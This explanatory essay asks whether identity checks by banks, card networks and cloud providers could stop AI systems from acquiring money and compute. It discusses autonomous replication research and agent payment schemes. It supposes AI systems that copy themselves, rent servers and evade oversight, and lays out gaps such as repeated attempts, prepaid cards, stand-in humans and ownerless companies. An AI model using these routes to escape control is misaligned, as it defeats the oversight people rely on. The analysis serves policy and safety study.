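# Identity checks in banking, payments and cloud computing as a limit on AI systems acquiring money and compute

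## What do identity checks ask for, and what would an AI need to buy?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks and many other financial firms to establish who their customers are, both before and while serving them. Governments wrote these rules to combat money laundering (disguising the source of criminal income) and the financing of terrorism. More recently, some have argued that the rules could also limit AI systems. Humans and companies are legal persons, meaning they can hold rights and duties under the law, but no AI system is one today. If banks, card networks and cloud providers (firms that rent out computers over the internet) serve only customers they have identified, an AI system that nobody controls would have to find a human or company to front for it, or do without money and computing power.

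That inference is only as good as the checks, and they vary more than the phrase "identity check" suggests.

### What a bank does with a new customer

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Its Caribbean counterpart publishes the relevant text as CFATF's *Recommendation 10*. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026) gives banks more detailed guidance. Both documents use the official term "customer due diligence", which here means the same as KYC and has three parts.

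A bank first identifies the customer by taking a name and other details and checking them against a passport, or other documents or data from a reliable source independent of the customer. Anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names are not allowed. If the customer is a company, the bank must also look for the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it, and take reasonable steps to verify that person's identity. Anyone who acts for the customer must show that they are authorised.

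The bank then assesses the customer's risk. It finds out what the account is for, how much money will probably pass through it and how often, and uses the answers to build a profile that determines how closely it checks the customer. The Basel Committee accepts basic procedures for someone who expects to keep a small balance and make routine payments, but wants enhanced ones for a customer planning a large balance and regular transfers abroad. The difference is deliberate, as the committee also warns banks against policies so strict that they shut out poor or disadvantaged people.

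For as long as the account is open, the bank compares transactions with the customer's profile and looks for payments that make no economic sense or do not fit what the customer normally does. If something looks suspicious, the bank reports it to the authorities and must not tell the customer. US law has the same structure, although the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, lists four requirements in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* because it separates customers from beneficial owners.

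Under FATF's recommendation, countries may let a bank finish verifying a customer's identity soon after taking them on if waiting would interrupt normal business, such as business not conducted face to face. In the meantime, the bank should limit what the customer can do. A bank that cannot complete the check must refuse the account or end the relationship. Banks must also carry out the full procedure when someone without an account makes a one-off transaction above 15,000 dollars or euros, counting linked payments together, or a transaction of any size if the bank suspects money laundering.

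Banks do all this because the law requires it and because failure can bring serious losses, including fines, lost funding, asset seizures and damage to reputation, according to the Basel Committee. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor profit from but could prevent, and gave accountants and lawyers with fraudulent clients as examples. A bank is in the same position. Because the threat of punishment falls on the bank, the bank still has a reason to check when the customer is software that no court can punish.

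The rules behind a bank's customer checks are meant to find the human behind an account, and nobody designed the checks to detect software. A bank can correctly identify a woman, profile her and see nothing odd in her payments even if a program on her laptop is choosing every one of them.

### What an AI system would have to obtain

The usual account of an AI system operating outside human control comes from *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which calls the capability autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has it to the extent that it can, on its own, make money, turn money or other resources into more computing power, install its weights (the numbers that training produced and that make up the model) on new machines, and change approach when a strategy fails. The first two abilities are economic. *RepliBench*,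 a set of tests for the same danger from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a similar list: obtaining the weights, copying them onto new machines, obtaining resources, and keeping hold of the machines afterwards.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape from a developer's servers out of the 2023 definition because they wanted a threshold that would still mean something after someone had leaked or stolen the weights. Once the weights are on the open internet, the number of copies depends mostly on the supply of machines to run them on, and machines cost money.

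*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post written at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, focuses on whether an AI could earn enough to rent the hardware it runs on. In its example, a GPU (the kind of chip that runs AI models) rents for one dollar an hour, so the AI would have to earn a dollar an hour, continuously and without help. If it could, the post predicts something like exponential growth, probably up to a plateau.

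A dollar an hour only keeps one copy running, and growth needs a surplus. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy earns $1.50 an hour, pays $1.00 in rent, and needs $720 to set up another. The surplus of 50 cents an hour covers the setup in 1,440 hours, or sixty days. The population then doubles every two months and reaches 64 copies after about a year, with a combined rental bill of about $46,000 a month. If income falls to 99 cents an hour, the population dies out. A small change in earnings, or in the cost of getting a machine, can decide whether the population grows or dies out, so a barrier that only makes purchases slower and more expensive could matter a lot. A customer whose monthly bill rises from $720 to $46,000 in a year also no longer looks like the low-risk customer for whom basic procedures were enough.

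Kinniment and colleagues also worried about AI systems acquiring resources because it makes testing harder. Developers test a model to put a limit on the harm it could do. If the model can buy its own computing power, that limit has to allow for years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could pay for their own further training, or carry out crude schemes such as blackmail on an enormous scale. Testing one copy for an afternoon gives little evidence of what they could do.

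The system needs only a way to receive money, a way to pay it out, and something to run on. The last can be either rented servers that hold its own weights or a paid account with a company that hosts a model and answers requests over the internet.

| What the system needs | Who could refuse |
|---|---|
| A way to receive money | A bank or payment company; for digital currency, the exchange that converts it into ordinary money |
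| A way to pay | The bank behind the account, the card issuer, the card network |
| Rented servers for its own weights | The cloud provider |
| Paid access to a hosted model | The AI company that runs the model |

The last row covers an AI that calls on someone else's model, even though such an AI has not copied itself anywhere. It is included because an AI agent (a system that takes actions towards a goal) is often just a fairly small control program that sends requests to a large model and carries out the replies. All four agents that Kinniment and colleagues built worked this way, using models that OpenAI and Anthropic hosted. Such a program can run on a cheap machine, but the model's host can cut it off, whereas a system with its own weights can move to another compute provider.

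The gatekeepers in the right-hand column do not all check to the same standard. Banks have the legal duties described above. For cloud providers, BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, describes how bank-style due diligence might work, with customer records, risk profiles and reports of suspicious use. It adds that no such scheme exists; government proposals are covered later. AI companies have begun checking some customers voluntarily. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for business records, a government-issued ID or both before it opens certain products, features or models. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and a customer who is turned down keeps their existing access. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar request for a physical photo ID, for "a few use cases". Most access to these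 AI companies' services does not require such checks.

Research on replication has tended to skip identity checks. Kinniment and colleagues gave the agent its credentials for most of their tasks, because they wanted to measure other abilities and their agents often failed to create accounts. They supplied a cloud account for the tasks about installing models, and an email account and a debit card for a simulated fraud. When AISI tested identity checks, the models of the time failed completely at a simple simulated KYC check, though they were good at navigating cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. AISI concluded that the models would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system "without human enablers". It also expected the result to become outdated, because better image generators had come out since the test.

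### The chokepoint claim

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, call banks a "chokepoint" because ordinary money generally has to pass through a financial institution, which can monitor, stop or freeze it. A chokepoint is a step that every route to a resource must pass through and where someone can refuse. Applied to AI, the claim is that a system cannot buy anything important, especially computing power, unless a real human or company has been identified somewhere along the way.

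Stated like that, the claim has two parts, and either can be false on its own. The first is that every route from earning money to running on a machine passes an identity check. The second is that the checks reliably stop customers with no real and answerable person behind them. A single complete route without a check refutes the first part, however good the checks are elsewhere. The second part depends on error rates, and the evidence for it has to come from how the checks perform against people who try to beat them.

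An identity check that catches most false applicants can still fail to stop one who keeps trying. Suppose a check catches nine false applicants in ten, and that attempts are independent. An applicant who tries once gets through 10% of the time, but one who tries ten times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Software can easily make that many attempts. Assuming independence favors the applicant, since banks can share information and a failed attempt may spoil the next. If any route has no check at all, an applicant can get through that way regardless of the catch rates on the others.

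An open route may matter less if it is narrow. Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency is an open route, because a transfer between two addresses on a blockchain (a shared public ledger that no one company runs) needs no bank's consent. They grant that control returns where people exchange crypto for ordinary money or goods. Whether that control closes the route depends on scale. An AI that could pay for only a dozen small servers would be far from the millions of copies that worried Kinniment and colleagues. But according to *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an adaptive system "only needs to persist in one place to spread again", and on that view even a dozen servers is too many. Much of the disagreement over identity checks is about which view is right, and so, in part, was the 2024 dispute over replication, discussed later.

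The claim also covers only purchases. An AI system that broke into other people's computers and ran there would not have to pass a bank's or cloud provider's identity check to get that compute.

### Stopping, naming and freezing

People who disagree about whether KYC works often have different effects in mind. A check can prevent a purchase, because the firm refuses a customer it cannot identify. It can also attribute a purchase by leaving a record that leads to a person. The Basel Committee wants banks to keep their due-diligence records for at least five years after the relationship ends, partly so that investigators can use them. The institution that runs an account can also freeze the money in it later.

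An identity check that fails to keep an AI system from buying things may still help the police trace the account holder or let the bank freeze the account. If a man knowingly opens an account in his own name and lets an AI system use it, the police can identify him and the bank can block the account. If the name is stolen, the record points to a victim, and if it is invented, the record points to nobody. The bank can still block the account in either case, because freezing it does not depend on having the right name.

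The freezing duty in the Basel Committee's guidance applies to people and organisations on government sanctions lists, and a replicating AI would not be on one. The committee's more relevant advice is that a bank should close or block an account when it finds identity problems it cannot resolve, but this works only if the bank notices the problems. With a self-custody wallet, a blockchain account controlled by whoever holds its secret key, no company in between can block the account, although Marino and Juels note that the issuers of some stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar) have kept the power to freeze their tokens.

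Attribution works through deterrence. Fear of prosecution can deter a person who lends an AI system their name, but not the system, which has no name to lose. Attribution therefore restrains AI only through the humans who might help it, and an ownerless agent (one with no human or organisation answerable for it) would escape it unless it needed such a helper. When people use AI as a tool for fraud, a name and a frozen balance may be most of what the authorities want. These measures may come too late against an AI that copies itself. By the time a bank has frozen the account that paid for the first server, copies may be running on others, and the freeze does not affect those until their own bills fall due.

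## Can a bank account exist without a human or company behind it?

A US bank cannot lawfully accept an AI system as a customer, because an AI system does not meet the legal definition of one. A company does, and legal scholars have argued for a decade over whether a company needs any humans in it.

### The customer has to be a person

Federal regulation requires every US bank to have a customer identification programme (CIP), a written procedure for collecting and verifying a customer's identity (eCFR, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*). The requirement applies only to "customers". FindLaw's *§ 31.1020.100 Definitions* defines a customer as a person that opens a new account, or an individual who opens one for somebody without legal capacity, such as a child, or for "an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club". The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) defines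 "person" with a list that starts with individuals, corporations and partnerships and ends with "all entities cognizable as legal personalities".

An AI system cannot be the person that opens an account, because it is not an individual or any of the listed organisations, and no US law gives it legal personality. If a woman opens an account and tells the bank that it is for her AI agent, then on a natural reading she is the customer and the agent is in the position of the civic club. She is also the customer if the agent opens the account for her. Under FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual that federal bank examiners use, when an agent opens an account for another person, the bank must identify that other person as the customer.

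The barrier depends on what the law counts as a person, which banking regulators do not control. If a legislature made AI systems legal persons, they would fall under the last words of the definition and could become bank customers without any change to the CIP rule. They might face a lighter check than companies, because the ownership rule described below applies to partnerships and to entities created by filing a document with a state office. An AI system that became a legal person directly by statute would be neither, so a bank would need its name, a physical location and an identification number, but would not have to identify a human who controls it.

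For now, the bank must collect a human customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before it opens the account. Americans give a taxpayer number, while foreigners can instead give the number of a passport or another government document. A company provides the same information except for a date of birth, and gives a place of business as its address.

The bank can verify a customer's identity within a "reasonable time" after opening the account, and it needs only a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It can rely on a passport or driving licence. Without documents, it can compare the customer's answers with a credit bureau's file or a public database, or ask another bank for a reference. The customer need not appear in person, but the bank must have a procedure for people who don't. For a company, articles of incorporation or a business licence may be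 enough. The bank has to look into the individuals who control the company's account, such as its signatories, only if its risk assessment calls for it and it cannot verify the company another way. So under the CIP rule alone, a bank could verify a company without checking any human's identity.

### Finding the human in a company

A second regulation, eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, closes most of that gap. A bank that opens an account for a company must identify each individual, "if any", who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of it, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as a chief executive or managing member. A company with five equal shareholders has no owner to report, since each holds 20 percent, but it still has to name someone in control. Nonprofit corporations, which have no owners in the ordinary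 sense, need to name only the person in control.

The rule exempts some customers that other authorities already supervise, including regulated banks, state-regulated insurers and companies whose shares are registered with the securities regulator. It also exempts a few narrow kinds of credit, such as retail store credit up to $50,000. These exemptions don't cover a small private company that wants an ordinary account to send and receive money.

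Many other countries base their rules on FATF's Recommendation 10. The EU's version is in Regulation 2024/1624, which applies directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. The recommendation and the regulation are worded differently from the American rules, as the table shows, but an AI system cannot be the customer under any of them.

| | US rules | FATF standard | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
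| Who can be a customer | Humans, companies and other bodies with legal personality | Humans, legal persons, and arrangements such as trusts | Humans, legal entities, trustees, and other organisations with legal capacity |
| Which owners the bank looks for | Any human with 25% or more | Humans with a controlling interest; 25% is an example | Humans with 25% or more, or with control by other means |
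| If no owner qualifies | The bank still needs one human in control, as it does for every company | The bank identifies the senior manager | The bank identifies the senior managers |
| Person who acts for a company | The bank verifies this person only if it cannot verify the company otherwise | The bank verifies identity and authority | The bank verifies identity and authority |

US rules are less strict than EU rules about identifying the person who opens a company's account, but stricter about identifying the person who controls the company. If an EU bank cannot identify a company's owner, it identifies the senior managers instead. A US bank must identify a person in control of nearly every private company, whoever owns it.

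### A company with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that US law already permits a company that no human owns or runs. He relies on the limited liability company (LLC), whose members can govern it almost entirely through a private contract called the operating agreement. In his example, a founder sets up an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a piece of software decides, and then resigns. If the company survives the resignation, it can still own property and make contracts. The software would then have the practical powers of a legal person even though no legislature had made it one.

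Much depends on whether the company can survive without members. Under the model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule, because the statute does not list it among the terms that members cannot change. Two companies that owned each other would also have no human owner, but each would always have a member.

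In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepted the analysis and found it alarming. A company gives software an identity it can use to trade and accumulate wealth without revealing that it is software. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime, where having no human to punish is an advantage. He doubted that governments could stop them, because American states do not know who controls the companies they charter and compete for the fees those companies pay, and a company can escape one state's law by moving to another.

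Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, have doubted that courts would read the statutes this way. They argue that legislators who let people customise their companies did not mean to create artificial persons with no people in them, and that a judge might well refuse to recognise such an entity on the strength of a drafting gap. Bayern replied that the critics are predicting that judges will ignore the text because they dislike its consequences. Bayern's reading of the wording is more convincing, but nobody can be confident how a court would rule. His argument is harder to make for corporations than for LLCs, since Delaware requires corporate directors to be natural persons (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026, *How to Count AIs*).

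The dispute matters less for bank accounts, because an LLC with no humans could be valid under company law and still be unable to truthfully name the individual a US bank requires. If Bayern is right and an LLC with no members applies for an account, it has no owners to report, which the words "if any" allow for. But it must also name one individual who controls, manages or directs it, and software is not an individual. The bank normally gets this information from "the individual opening the account", who must certify that it is accurate to the best of their knowledge.

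A bank account could have a person behind it in name only, if someone agreed to be falsely listed as controlling the company that holds it. The bank must verify that the person named is real and is who they claim to be, but not that they control the company. FinCEN treats these as separate questions, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule*, and a bank may rely on what the company tells it unless it knows of facts that reasonably cast doubt on the answer. A willing person with a genuine passport and a made-up role at the company would therefore pass the formal check. The experiments with shell companies, discussed later, examine how often real banks catch such applicants.

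In Bayern's example, the founder could open the account before resigning and answer every question honestly, because the company would still have a human in control. The certificate would become false only when the founder left. Whether the bank found out would depend on how often it rechecked who controls the company, and US rules on rechecking have recently become more relaxed.

### What the US cut in 2025 and 2026

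Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021 to combat the misuse of anonymous shell companies, according to Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement*. Companies were to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. That would have partly answered LoPucki's complaint, because at least one government agency would have had a list of the humans who supposedly controlled each company.

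In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting US companies and US persons from beneficial ownership reporting. It made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026 and will delete the information that US persons had already submitted (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The final rule took effect three days later (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*). Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the US still have to report, and they report only their foreign owners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the old requirement burdensome for "millions of law-abiding business owners" and said that dropping it does not compromise national security.

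Banks must still ask companies who owns them, because that duty comes from the separate regulation described above. But they have lost a possible second source, FinCEN's database, which the Act provided for them to consult with the customer's consent. European banks will still be able to compare a company's answer with national ownership registers, and the new EU regulation requires them to report discrepancies. An American bank that doubts what a US company says about who runs it has to find evidence elsewhere.

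The bank's own duty to identify a company's owners has also shrunk a little. Until this year, a bank had to identify a company's beneficial owners each time the company opened a new account. NCUA's *FinCEN Order Amends Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), from the US regulator of credit unions, describes an order of 13 February 2026 that requires this only when the company opens its first account, when the institution learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or when the institution's own risk-based procedures require it. FinCEN considered the change unlikely to undermine the system, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government.

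In November 2026 FinCEN proposed making this relief a permanent part of the regulation. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) reports that comments are due by 19 January 2027 and that the existing rule, as the February order modified it, applies in the meantime. Banks could take ownership information from third parties but would still need the customer's certificate. They could no longer verify a beneficial owner's identity with an individual taxpayer identification number, which the tax authority gives to people who cannot get a Social Security number. They could also ask about immigration status where they saw a risk. Travis Hill, chair of the bank regulator FDIC (2026), welcomed the proposal because it would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats. The proposal would leave the ownership and control tests as they are.

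These repeated checks surely wasted most businesses' time, and FinCEN may be right that they rarely hindered money launderers. They could have mattered in the unusual case of a company whose only human has left, because every new account used to require someone to certify again who was in control. The CIP rule never required a similar repeat check, because an existing account holder opening another account does not count as a "customer" if the bank reasonably believes it knows the holder's true identity.

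### Whose acts are they?

Most AI agents with access to money will not need an empty company, because they will use an account that belongs to the person or business they work for. Traditionally, agency law determines who is responsible. It treats an agent's authorised acts as the acts of the principal, the person the agent acts for, so when a company's treasurer wires money to a supplier, the company has paid.

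The law and the software industry mean different things by "agent". Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, start from the standard American legal definition, in which one person agrees that another person shall act on their behalf and subject to their control. An AI system is not a person, so it cannot be an agent in this sense. Desai and Riedl regard it as software and use agency law to identify what can go wrong when someone acts for you, such as exceeding their authority or serving somebody else's interests.

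The account holder remains responsible when the AI is treated as a tool. If anything, they have less room to argue than they would with a human agent, since an employer can sometimes show that a human agent acted without authority and should bear the loss personally. Software has no assets of its own and cannot be sued. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its customer-service chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It did not need to call the chatbot an agent, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

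If an AI agent has no owner, a court has no person or company to which it can attribute the agent's actions. Arbel and colleagues call tying each AI action to a human principal "thin" identification, and compare it with KYC. They consider it necessary but insufficient, because AI systems will increasingly make decisions that no human conceived or reviewed, and punishing the human will not always change what the system does. They would therefore put legal duties on AI-run companies with human owners. Desai and Riedl are more optimistic that engineers can keep agents in check through training and limits on the interfaces by which programs use each other. Both sides assume that somebody set the agent to work. A bank account can help identify whoever did so, unless the named customer is a stand-in, in which case the account is misleading.

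### What the bank sees afterwards

US regulators note in their guidance on the CIP rule, published by FinCEN, that an identification programme alone does not meet a bank's other obligations, such as reporting suspicious activity. For that reporting, the bank relies on the risk profile and monitoring described earlier.

The US rule, set out in *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (Federal Register, 2016), allows a bank's profile of a customer to consist of obvious facts such as the type of customer and the type of account. The bank need not give the customer a risk rating, but it must update its information about the customer, including the beneficial owners, where the risk warrants it.

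Suppose a man with a verified account hands it over to an AI system. The system then fits the definition of an "autonomous financial agent" in *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, because it holds accounts or delegated payment credentials and makes transactions without human approval of each one. The man's name, address, tax number and profile stay the same. If the system receives about as much money as he did and pays similar bills, nothing the bank compares would reveal the change. None of these US rules obliges the bank to ask whether a human chooses the payments. Banks also have controls to detect thieves who take over an account, but these are designed to detect access the customer did not allow.

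The bank might notice a change in the account's payments. A retired teacher whose account suddenly receives hundreds of small payments from strangers and sends most of the money to a server company no longer fits her profile, and the bank should ask questions. The same payments would look ordinary in the account of a small software business, which would be expected to sell to strangers and rent servers. Monitoring is therefore weakest where an AI system would be most likely to do business, and it depends on how the customer described that business when opening the account. Even in the teacher's case, the bank would be looking for fraud or money laundering. If she explained that she had started an online shop and could show real sales, the bank might accept her explanation, which would be true but incomplete.

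US banks must keep a customer's identifying information until five years after the account closes, as the Basel Committee advises. They may discard the record of how they verified that information five years after making the record. A bank may therefore have a name on file for an eight-year-old account but no longer be able to show which document, if any, it relied on.

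## Who has to be identified when an AI agent pays by card?

Several firms handle a card payment, and each has identified somebody different. Usually only the bank that issued the card has a legal duty to know who the buyer is. Card networks are now adding separate checks that vet the AI agent and record what its user allowed it to buy.

### The firms behind one payment

Suppose a woman lets an AI agent buy a $40 software subscription with her credit card. The shop sends the card details to its acquirer, the bank or payment company that handles its card payments. The acquirer passes the request through the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that gave her the card. If the issuer approves, it pays the acquirer, the acquirer pays the shop, and the woman owes the issuer $40.

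A US card issuer must identify the person who opens a credit card account, because the bank identification rule covers credit accounts. The rule's one concession for credit cards is that the issuer may get an applicant's details from a third party, such as a credit bureau, instead of from the applicant. The rule applies only to whoever opens the account, so when an employer orders cards for its staff, the employer is the customer and the rule does not require the issuer to verify each employee who carries a card.

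The network does not deal directly with the woman or the shop. Visa says its rules govern the financial institutions that take part in its system, and it tells merchants that their agreement to accept cards is with their acquirer. In most trades, the shop has no duty to identify its customers.

| Firm | Whom it has identified | Under what rule |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Whoever opened the card account | Bank identification law |
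| Card network | The issuers and acquirers that belong to it | Its own membership rules |
| Acquirer | The shop | Network rules, plus bank law if a bank opens an account for the shop |
| Shop | Usually nobody, though it may recognise a returning customer | Usually none |

The payment therefore relies on an identity check that the issuer may have made years earlier. As with a bank account, nobody has to ask whether a program chose the purchase.

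### Prepaid cards below the limit

Some prepaid cards have no identified holder, because lawmakers decided that small sums did not justify the cost of checking. Under 2016 guidance from FinCEN and the US bank regulators, a prepaid card from a bank creates a customer account if the holder can add money to it or borrow with it. An ordinary gift card allows neither, so the bank does not have to identify the person who uses it. For prepaid schemes that other companies run, FinCEN exempts cards worth up to $1,000 if holders cannot use them abroad or send money to each other. Cards for a single retailer or group of retailers are exempt up to $2,000.

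The EU's limits are lower. Under the directive that the new EU regulation will replace in July 2027, member states may exempt cards that hold no more than €150, but the exemption does not cover online payments above €50.

Prepaid cards leave a gap in identity checks, but it is small and hard to widen. At a dollar an hour, a $1,000 card would pay for one GPU for about six weeks. That might be enough to keep one copy of an AI system running, if the compute provider accepted the card. The 64 copies in the earlier example would need 46 cards a month, and somebody would have to buy them. US retailers also have to guard against selling one person more than $10,000 of prepaid cards in a day, or they come under anti-money-laundering rules themselves.

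### Taking payments

To earn money by card, a seller needs a merchant account, and the acquirer checks a new merchant more closely than a shop checks a new customer. Visa holds acquirers responsible for overseeing their merchants and the payment companies that sign merchants up. (Visa's rules call those companies "third-party agents", a term that has nothing to do with AI.)

Acquirers check what a merchant sells as well as who owns it. According to *How Visa and Mastercard Ensure Compliance for Acquirers and Issuers*, by the payment company DECTA, they do this before taking on a merchant, rather than waiting for a complaint, because of a Mastercard programme from 2005 against illegal sales and sales that could damage its brand. Another Mastercard programme reviews merchants that have both questionable transactions and too many chargebacks (payments that the buyer's bank reverses after a dispute).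 Acquirers also have their own reason to be careful, since they can be left with the loss if a merchant disappears before its customers dispute their payments.

Earning by card is therefore harder for an AI system than spending. A program with a card number relies on a check that somebody else has already passed, but a new merchant account requires a new check and continued monitoring of sales. Selling through an existing business would be easier, because its owner has already passed the check. But if the 64 copies shared one merchant account, it would take in about $69,000 a month, and an acquirer would have reason to look at what the business was selling.

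### Approved agents and their credentials

Until recently, a program that tried to pay at an online checkout risked being blocked simply because it wasn't human. Visa's strategy chief, Forestell (2025), writes in *From bot to buyer* that merchants have spent decades tuning their systems to detect activity that does not look human, and that AI agents often set those systems off. In Daly (2026), *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, an executive at the payments firm FinteqHub gives the example of a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server with no sign of anyone browsing the site, which looks like fraud but is normal for an AI agent.

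Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops tell the two apart (Visa, 2025). An agent must first be accepted into a Visa programme that vets it for trust and reliability, and it receives its own key for digital signatures, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent then signs each request it sends to a shop, and the shop checks the signature with a matching public key, as described in Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. A valid signature shows that the request came from an approved agent and that nobody altered it on the way.

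The signed message includes the agent's intent to look up or buy a particular product and whether the consumer has an account with the shop or has dealt with it before. It can also include payment details. This lets the shop recognise a customer it already knows, but for a first-time buyer the shop still depends on the issuer having identified the cardholder. Forestell describes the message as showing the merchant who the consumer behind the agent is, which is overstated for first-time buyers.

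Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, also requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay for anything. It gives them "Agentic Tokens", according to Mastercard (2025). A token is a substitute for a card number. The payments vendor Eco claims, in *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained*, that each token works only for one agent, which never handles the real card number. Eco also says that the scheme covered every US Mastercard holder by November 2025, which would mean that all of them could use it but doesn't show how many did.

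Both networks are extending these schemes. Visa now has a directory of agents and merchants that it has verified (PYMNTS, *Visa Launches AI and Stablecoin Tools to Power Agentic Commerce*, 2026). Its Agent Score rates how well agents can use a merchant's website, not the agents themselves. Visa is also helping issuers test agent payments through a programme that opened in Europe in March 2026 with 21 named banks and payment firms, including Barclays and Revolut (PYMNTS, *Visa Launches Agentic Ready Program to Help Banks Test AI Payments*). The programme reached Asia Pacific the next month, with more than 50 partners (Visa, 2026).

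### Recording what the user allowed

A shop that knows an agent is genuine still does not know whether its user wanted the purchase. Mastercard and Google's answer is Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard's digital chief Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, presents as a tamper-resistant record of the cardholder, the instructions and the purchase. The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), builds the record out of signed documents, each of which authorises the next:

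1. The card provider gives the user a credential that lasts about a year. It contains identity details such as an email address, the last four digits of the card, and a public key for the user's phone or other device.
2. The user signs her instructions with the device's key and names the agent that may carry them out. She might allow it to spend up to $300 on tennis equipment at one shop. These instructions last between 24 hours and 30 days.
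3. The agent signs the purchase itself, and this signature lasts about five minutes. The network receives the payment details and the shop receives the contents of the basket, with a shared code that shows they belong together.

If the user approves the final basket herself, the agent only forwards her approval, which expires after about 15 minutes.

Software can enforce the limits on amount and seller, but descriptions such as brand, color and size only provide context, so an agent could stay within its budget and still buy the wrong thing. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, expect disputes over such purchases, for example when a customer receives running shoes she would never have chosen. They think the outcome may depend on whether anyone can prove what she told the agent to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) similarly lets the user restrict the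 payee, the means of payment, the amount of each purchase and the total budget (listed in AP2's *Payment Mandate*). As of early 2026, Mao and colleagues regarded AP2 as a research proposal with no widely adopted implementation.

Mastercard's specification does not cover how a card issuer enrols its users. The chain of signatures starts with a person the issuer has already identified, so it cannot correct a mistake in that identification. A signature from the user's device shows only that a person or program had access to the key. Mastercard plans to use fingerprint or face checks on the device in Agent Pay, which would make it harder for software to sign in place of the user.

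### Know your agent

The payments industry uses the term know-your-agent (KYA) for checks that tie an AI agent to its operator, permissions and spending limits. Zhuoqun Bian, who runs the business technology arm of the Chinese payments group Ant, summed them up as establishing who the agent is, who it belongs to and who authorised it (Gordon 2026, *'Know your agent'*). *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong 2026) sets out a fuller version with five checks, which the table compares with banks' existing checks on human and company customers.

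| KYA check | What a firm should establish | Closest KYC duty |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A lasting identifier, the operator, and the legal person who ultimately stands behind the agent | Identifying the customer and the beneficial owner |
| Capability | What the agent can do, and which model and tools it uses | None |
| Authority | Which accounts it may use, up to what limits, and how to withdraw permission | Checking that someone acting for a customer is authorised |
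| Provenance | Which instruction, data and software version led to a payment | None; banks check whether a payment fits the customer |
| Recourse | Who can pause the agent, revoke its access or dispute what it did | Blocking or closing an account |

Gong stresses the difference between capability and authority, since an agent may be able to make a trade that its mandate does not permit. Gong also wants firms to keep monitoring agents after approving them, because an operator can change an agent's model or tools without changing its name. An ownerless agent has no legal person behind it, so it should fail the identity check and would struggle with recourse, but it could pass the other three checks.

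Identity companies have an interest in promoting KYA. The chief executive of one of them, Socure, proposed a similar list of identity, permissions, accountability and continuous monitoring in an article for the World Economic Forum. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) summarises the article and adds that the infrastructure for such checks does not yet exist at scale. The US standards agency, NIST, began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Registration alone would not be enough. Gong cites research that found many entries in open agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain were placeholders with no active agent behind them.

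The networks' directories should do better because the networks vet the entries, but each network runs its own directory. In September 2026, Ant's international payments business, Visa and Mastercard said they would work on a way to recognise each other's trusted agents, through a platform convened by Singapore's central bank. They plan to link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation, while each network keeps its own checks, according to McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*.

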